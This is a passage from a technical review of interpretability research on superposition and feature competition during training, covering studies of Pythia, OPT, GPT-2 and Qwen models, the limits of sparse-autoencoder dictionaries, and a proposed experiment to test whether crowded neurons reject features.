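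The task may matter too. Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in ResNet-18 on ImageNet, while Bereska and colleagues used the same type of network on CIFAR-10, which has only ten image classes, and found more effective features in the late layers. A harder task leaves less spare capacity, which could account for the difference, but nobody has compared the two tasks with the same measure. Bereska and colleagues propose training a single autoencoder on an ordinary network and its adversarially trained counterpart together, which could show whether wide networks keep their non-robust features and add defences, or replace them with a larger number of robust ones.

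## Does the same competition occur in large language models?

The small-network result carries over to large language models only if the models use superposition, their features compete during training, and crowded neurons in particular reject features. There is good evidence that language models use superposition. Studies that follow features through training find that some last and others fade, which is compatible with competition but doesn't establish it. None of these studies measured how many features a neuron carries during training, so they don't test whether crowded neurons reject features.

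### Superposition on individual neurons

A language model's neurons are in its MLP layers, which process each position in a text separately. In 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched these neurons for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers also published snapshots from training.

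Sparse probing starts from texts with known labels, such as the programming language of a file or whether a particular compound word is present. A simple classifier then predicts the label from the activity of at most k neurons. With k = 1, the method finds the single most informative neuron. If the classifier needs several neurons to do well, the model has probably spread the feature over them.

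In the early layers, many neurons responded to long lists of unrelated word sequences, but a few such neurons together could identify a compound like "social security". In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to serve a single broad feature, such as "this text is Python code". The method cannot confirm this, because proving that a neuron has only one feature would mean ruling out every other feature it might respond to.

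The weights suggest a similar difference between layers. Toy networks in superposition tend to have large input weights and negative biases, and by these signs the first quarter of the MLP layers used much more superposition than the rest. If crowding affects training, the effect is most likely to be visible in early layers. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but not every feature followed this pattern. Some gained a neuron of their own, some split into narrower features, and many didn't change.

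### Interference and model width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, asked whether superposition could explain why wider models have lower loss. They trained the reconstruction network described earlier on up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others. By adjusting the weight decay, they could make the network represent only the most frequent features or all of them. (They allowed negative weight decay, which pushes every feature's direction towards length 1.)

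When the network dropped the rarer features, the loss came from those features and depended on how common they were. When it represented every feature, the loss came from overlaps and fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. The earlier formula for minimum leakage explains this scaling, because the minimum is close to 1/m when features far outnumber dimensions. With 50,000 features, the minimum is 0.00098 for 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 for 2,000.

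Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature, and took its direction from its row in the model's last matrix, which turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. Every token's row had non-zero length, and there were far more tokens than dimensions, so the directions had to overlap. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, but the data were noisy and they didn't fit a curve to them.

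They did fit the models' loss on four collections of text, using

L = C/m^α + L₀,

with a separate constant L₀ for each combination of model family and text collection. The result was α = 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width therefore reduces the first term to about 53% of its previous value, compared with 50% for an exact 1/m law.

The loss is better evidence for Liu and colleagues' account than the overlaps, because the overlaps would also be about 1/m if the directions were random. As models get wider, the loss falls much faster than it would if they dropped the rarer tokens. If the toy model dropped them, with token frequencies like those of real text, doubling its width from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would cut the loss by only about 18%. However, the wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so depth could explain some of the fall. Liu and colleagues argue that the losses due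 to width and depth probably shrink at similar rates, but they didn't vary the two separately.

This evidence concerns shared dimensions rather than shared neurons, because the residual stream has no neurons. The vocabulary also stays fixed as a model gets wider, while the number of internal features may grow. If wider models activate more features at once, the total interference between features might not fall as fast as 1/m.

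### Learning speed under superposition

Sharing dimensions may also change the order in which a network learns features. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small "student" network to copy a fixed "teacher" that multiplies each of 1,024 features by a constant. The i-th most frequent feature occurred with probability proportional to 1/iᵃ, and its constant was 1/iᶜ.

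A student with a dimension for every feature learned the most frequent features first and the others in turn. In the middle of training, at time t, its loss fell as

t^−α, with α = (a + 2c − 1)/a.

For a = 1.1 and c = 0, α is 0.09, so halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as many steps. Students that had to fit the features into fewer dimensions had an α of about 1 for every a and c tested, so halving the loss took only twice as many steps. These students received the features through a fixed random matrix, which mixed rare and frequent features in every dimension, and they learned all the features at similar rates.

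The narrower students' advantage was temporary, because they eventually ran out of capacity and their loss levelled off, while the full-width student's loss could approach zero. The students also differed in more than width. Only the narrower ones had a ReLU and a bias on their outputs, and Chen and colleagues found that α ≈ 1 emerged only when both were present.

The experiment didn't use a language model, which would learn its embedding instead of keeping a random one. The fixed matrix also means the student can't move a feature to other dimensions or remove it from any, so the experiment can't show anything like rejection. It does show that sharing dimensions can help the network learn rare features without first learning the frequent ones.

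### When features form and fade

Testing whether features compete requires following them through training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses the same dictionary of features for many snapshots of the model. Feature i has one strength fᵢ for a given input and a separate direction vᵢ in each snapshot. A sparsity penalty shortens vᵢ in snapshots where the feature doesn't help, so the length of vᵢ indicates how strongly the feature is present.

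Ge and colleagues studied 32 snapshots from a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B. Some features were present in the untrained network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Features that respond to the preceding token formed between around steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

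Most features that formed during training were present in more than 60% of the snapshots. Because 20 of the 32 snapshots come from the first 10,000 steps, even a feature that forms at step 1,000 and never disappears is present in only about two thirds of them. Most of these features therefore lasted almost to the end of training.

Ge and colleagues report two results that come close to showing competition. The first is that the total capacity of all the features in the dictionary fell early in training and then rose, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. They suggest that the model compressed the features it had at its random start to make room for new ones. But the old features might also have faded because they were useless. If new features displaced them, an old feature should fade faster when a new one forms close to its direction, and Ge and colleagues didn't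 report that comparison.

The other result comes from sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with a noun several words back. Three features in turn contributed most to the correct answer. Two of them detected the end of a phrase like "near the desk", one more accurately than the other. This resembles the competition for remaining error described earlier, but confirming it would require blocking the more accurate feature and checking whether the other kept its role.

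### Which features last

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, argue that selection is largely over after the first 1% of training and favours features that respond to many different tokens. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of seven training snapshots, at four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They counted two features in successive snapshots as the same if their activity over 20,000 positions in text correlated at 0.5 or above. A feature was "born" if it had no match in the previous snapshot and "died" if it had none in the next.

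They also identified about 50 "carriers" in each model, broad features that lasted through most of the snapshots.

| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Broadest quarter of features at step 1,000: share that survived to the end | 43% | 38% |
| Narrowest quarter: share that survived to the end | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Carriers | 51 | 49 |
| Carriers already present at step 1,000 | 73% | 59% |
| Rise in loss after removing the carriers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
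| Rise in loss after removing similar but shorter-lived features | 0.57 | 0.14 |

The difference in survival is large, and removing the carriers did more damage than removing similar features that hadn't lasted. But in the smaller model, the uncertainty ranges for the two removals overlap, and nearly all the damage from removing carriers came from 19 that have no clear meaning, many of which respond to fragments of unusual characters. Removing the other 32 carriers had almost no effect.

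The timing is less certain. The claim about the first 1% depends on comparing a random network at step 0 with the next snapshot, at step 1,000. Births per step fell about 40-fold after that, but later snapshots are at least 9,000 steps apart. Features that form and disappear between snapshots aren't counted, so longer gaps make training look more stable.

The definition of a carrier also favours early features. A carrier has to be stable in at least four of the six snapshots after step 0, so a feature that forms after step 40,000 can't qualify. Stecher and colleagues report that every carrier was present at step 1,000 under their strictest definition, but this follows from requiring stability in all six snapshots. Even with the looser rule, 41% of the larger model's carriers appeared after step 1,000, and Ge and colleagues found whole classes of features that formed much later. Early selection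 therefore doesn't describe features in general, though it may describe the broadest and longest-lasting ones.

Activity at step 1,000 helped predict which features would become carriers. Given one future carrier and one other feature, a simple classifier ranked the carrier higher about four times in five. But carriers are rare, so only four of the 37 features it rated most likely became carriers.

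Stecher and colleagues suggest that broad features last because they receive gradient from more tokens. If so, broad features could outlast narrow ones without taking anything from them, unlike the winning frequency in the modular-addition networks. If the features do compete, a narrow feature should last longer when a broad one is missing. One could test this by suppressing selected broad features early in training, but Stecher and colleagues removed features only to measure the effect on the loss and did not train the model further.

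### A feature can survive while its sites fail

Both feature histories are based on the residual stream, so they measure whether a feature survives somewhere in the model's activity. In the Boolean networks, rejection happened at individual sites, and a clause could survive losing most of its sites. In a language model, many neurons could likewise reject a feature that lasts from step 1,000 to the end of training, and neither method would detect those rejections.

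A feature could also disappear because it had stopped being useful, even if all its neurons were lightly loaded. A promising site that never develops may leave no feature for a dictionary to find. Ge and colleagues' finding that most features last therefore isn't evidence against rejection, and the high death rate that Stecher and colleagues found for narrow features isn't evidence for it.

### When the dictionary is wrong

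A sparse autoencoder or crosscoder only estimates a language model's features, and its errors can look like features appearing or vanishing.

In the last layer that Stecher and colleagues studied in Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's loss kept improving. The layer's activity had become concentrated in far fewer dimensions, and the autoencoder could no longer describe it well. Replacing the activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction did more damage than replacing it with a constant average. Ten times more training for the autoencoder raised the count of active features only from 37 to 38. Most of the 573 feature "deaths" probably reflect a breakdown of the autoencoder's dictionary rather than a loss of abilities in the model.

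Dictionaries also find features in untrained models. Across the four layers of Pythia-160M, the autoencoders found 3,327 active features before training and 2,408 at the end, so the count alone is not a reliable measure of how many features the model learned.

Matching errors also accumulate. If matching failed 20% of the time at each of the five transitions between step 1,000 and the end, only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of features would appear to survive, even if none disappeared. A narrow feature is active on few of the 20,000 positions, so its correlation is noisier, and it can drop out of the count if its activity falls below the minimum. Part of the large survival gap between broad and narrow features could therefore come from the method. Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with models trained from other random starts, and the number of carriers changed by at most 12%, which supports the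 total but not the results for individual features.

A dictionary can also split one feature into several, or assign part of a general feature to a more specific one. For example, if it adds an entry for "France", its entry for "country" may stop responding to "France", even though the model still represents France as a country. Crosscoders avoid the need to match features between snapshots because they use one dictionary for all of them, but Ge and colleagues still found occasional splitting among very active features. A shared dictionary might also treat two similar features from different stages of training as one, making features look more persistent than they are.

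For rejection, the most serious errors would be those that increase with load. Suppose that neurons reject 20% of promising sites regardless of load. If the dictionary misses 10% of the surviving features on lightly loaded neurons and 40% on crowded ones, the apparent rejection rates are

1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% and 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 52%.

A bias could make crowded neurons seem to reject features almost twice as often, even if load had no effect. Such a bias is plausible because features are harder to separate when many share the same neurons.

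### Measuring rejection in a language model

A better test would use labelled features to measure rejection and a dictionary only to estimate load. Labels such as "French" or "social security" come from the text, so they mean the same thing at every snapshot. For each neuron and labelled feature, researchers could measure the site's strength as the neuron's average activity on text with the feature minus its average activity on otherwise similar text without it. A site would count as promising if its strength exceeded some threshold early in training. It would count as rejected if its strength later fell below that threshold while a probe could still read the feature from the whole layer.

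One could then fit

log-odds of rejection = cᵢ + β₁ × early strength + β₂ × load + β₃ × average activity,

where cᵢ is a constant for each feature, so that the comparison is between sites of the same feature. The average activity is there because a neuron that is active on almost everything may appear crowded without carrying many distinct features. If crowding matters, β₂ should be positive. Errors in the dictionary would now affect the estimate of load and not the outcome, so they would be more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one. Training two dictionaries on the same snapshot would show how large these errors are, since any disagreement between them can't come from changes in the model.

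This would still be a correlation, like the result in the Boolean networks. To test whether crowding causes neurons to reject features, researchers could take an early Pythia snapshot, give one crowded neuron and one lightly loaded neuron the same weak response to a feature, and resume training. They would repeat this for many randomly chosen features and check which neuron kept the response more often. Pythia-160M is small enough to make many such runs practical.

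The choice of features would matter, because the interference account predicts rejection only when mixtures of features are common. Suppose an early neuron detects both "social security" and "national park" by adding up evidence from the two words. It would then respond falsely to "national security", a common phrase that contains one word from each. A neuron that detects "social security" and "tennis court" would rarely receive such a mixture, since few texts contain "tennis security" or "social court". At equal load, the first neuron should be more likely to lose one of its features. If both neurons lost features equally often, this kind of interference would poorly explain rejection in language models.
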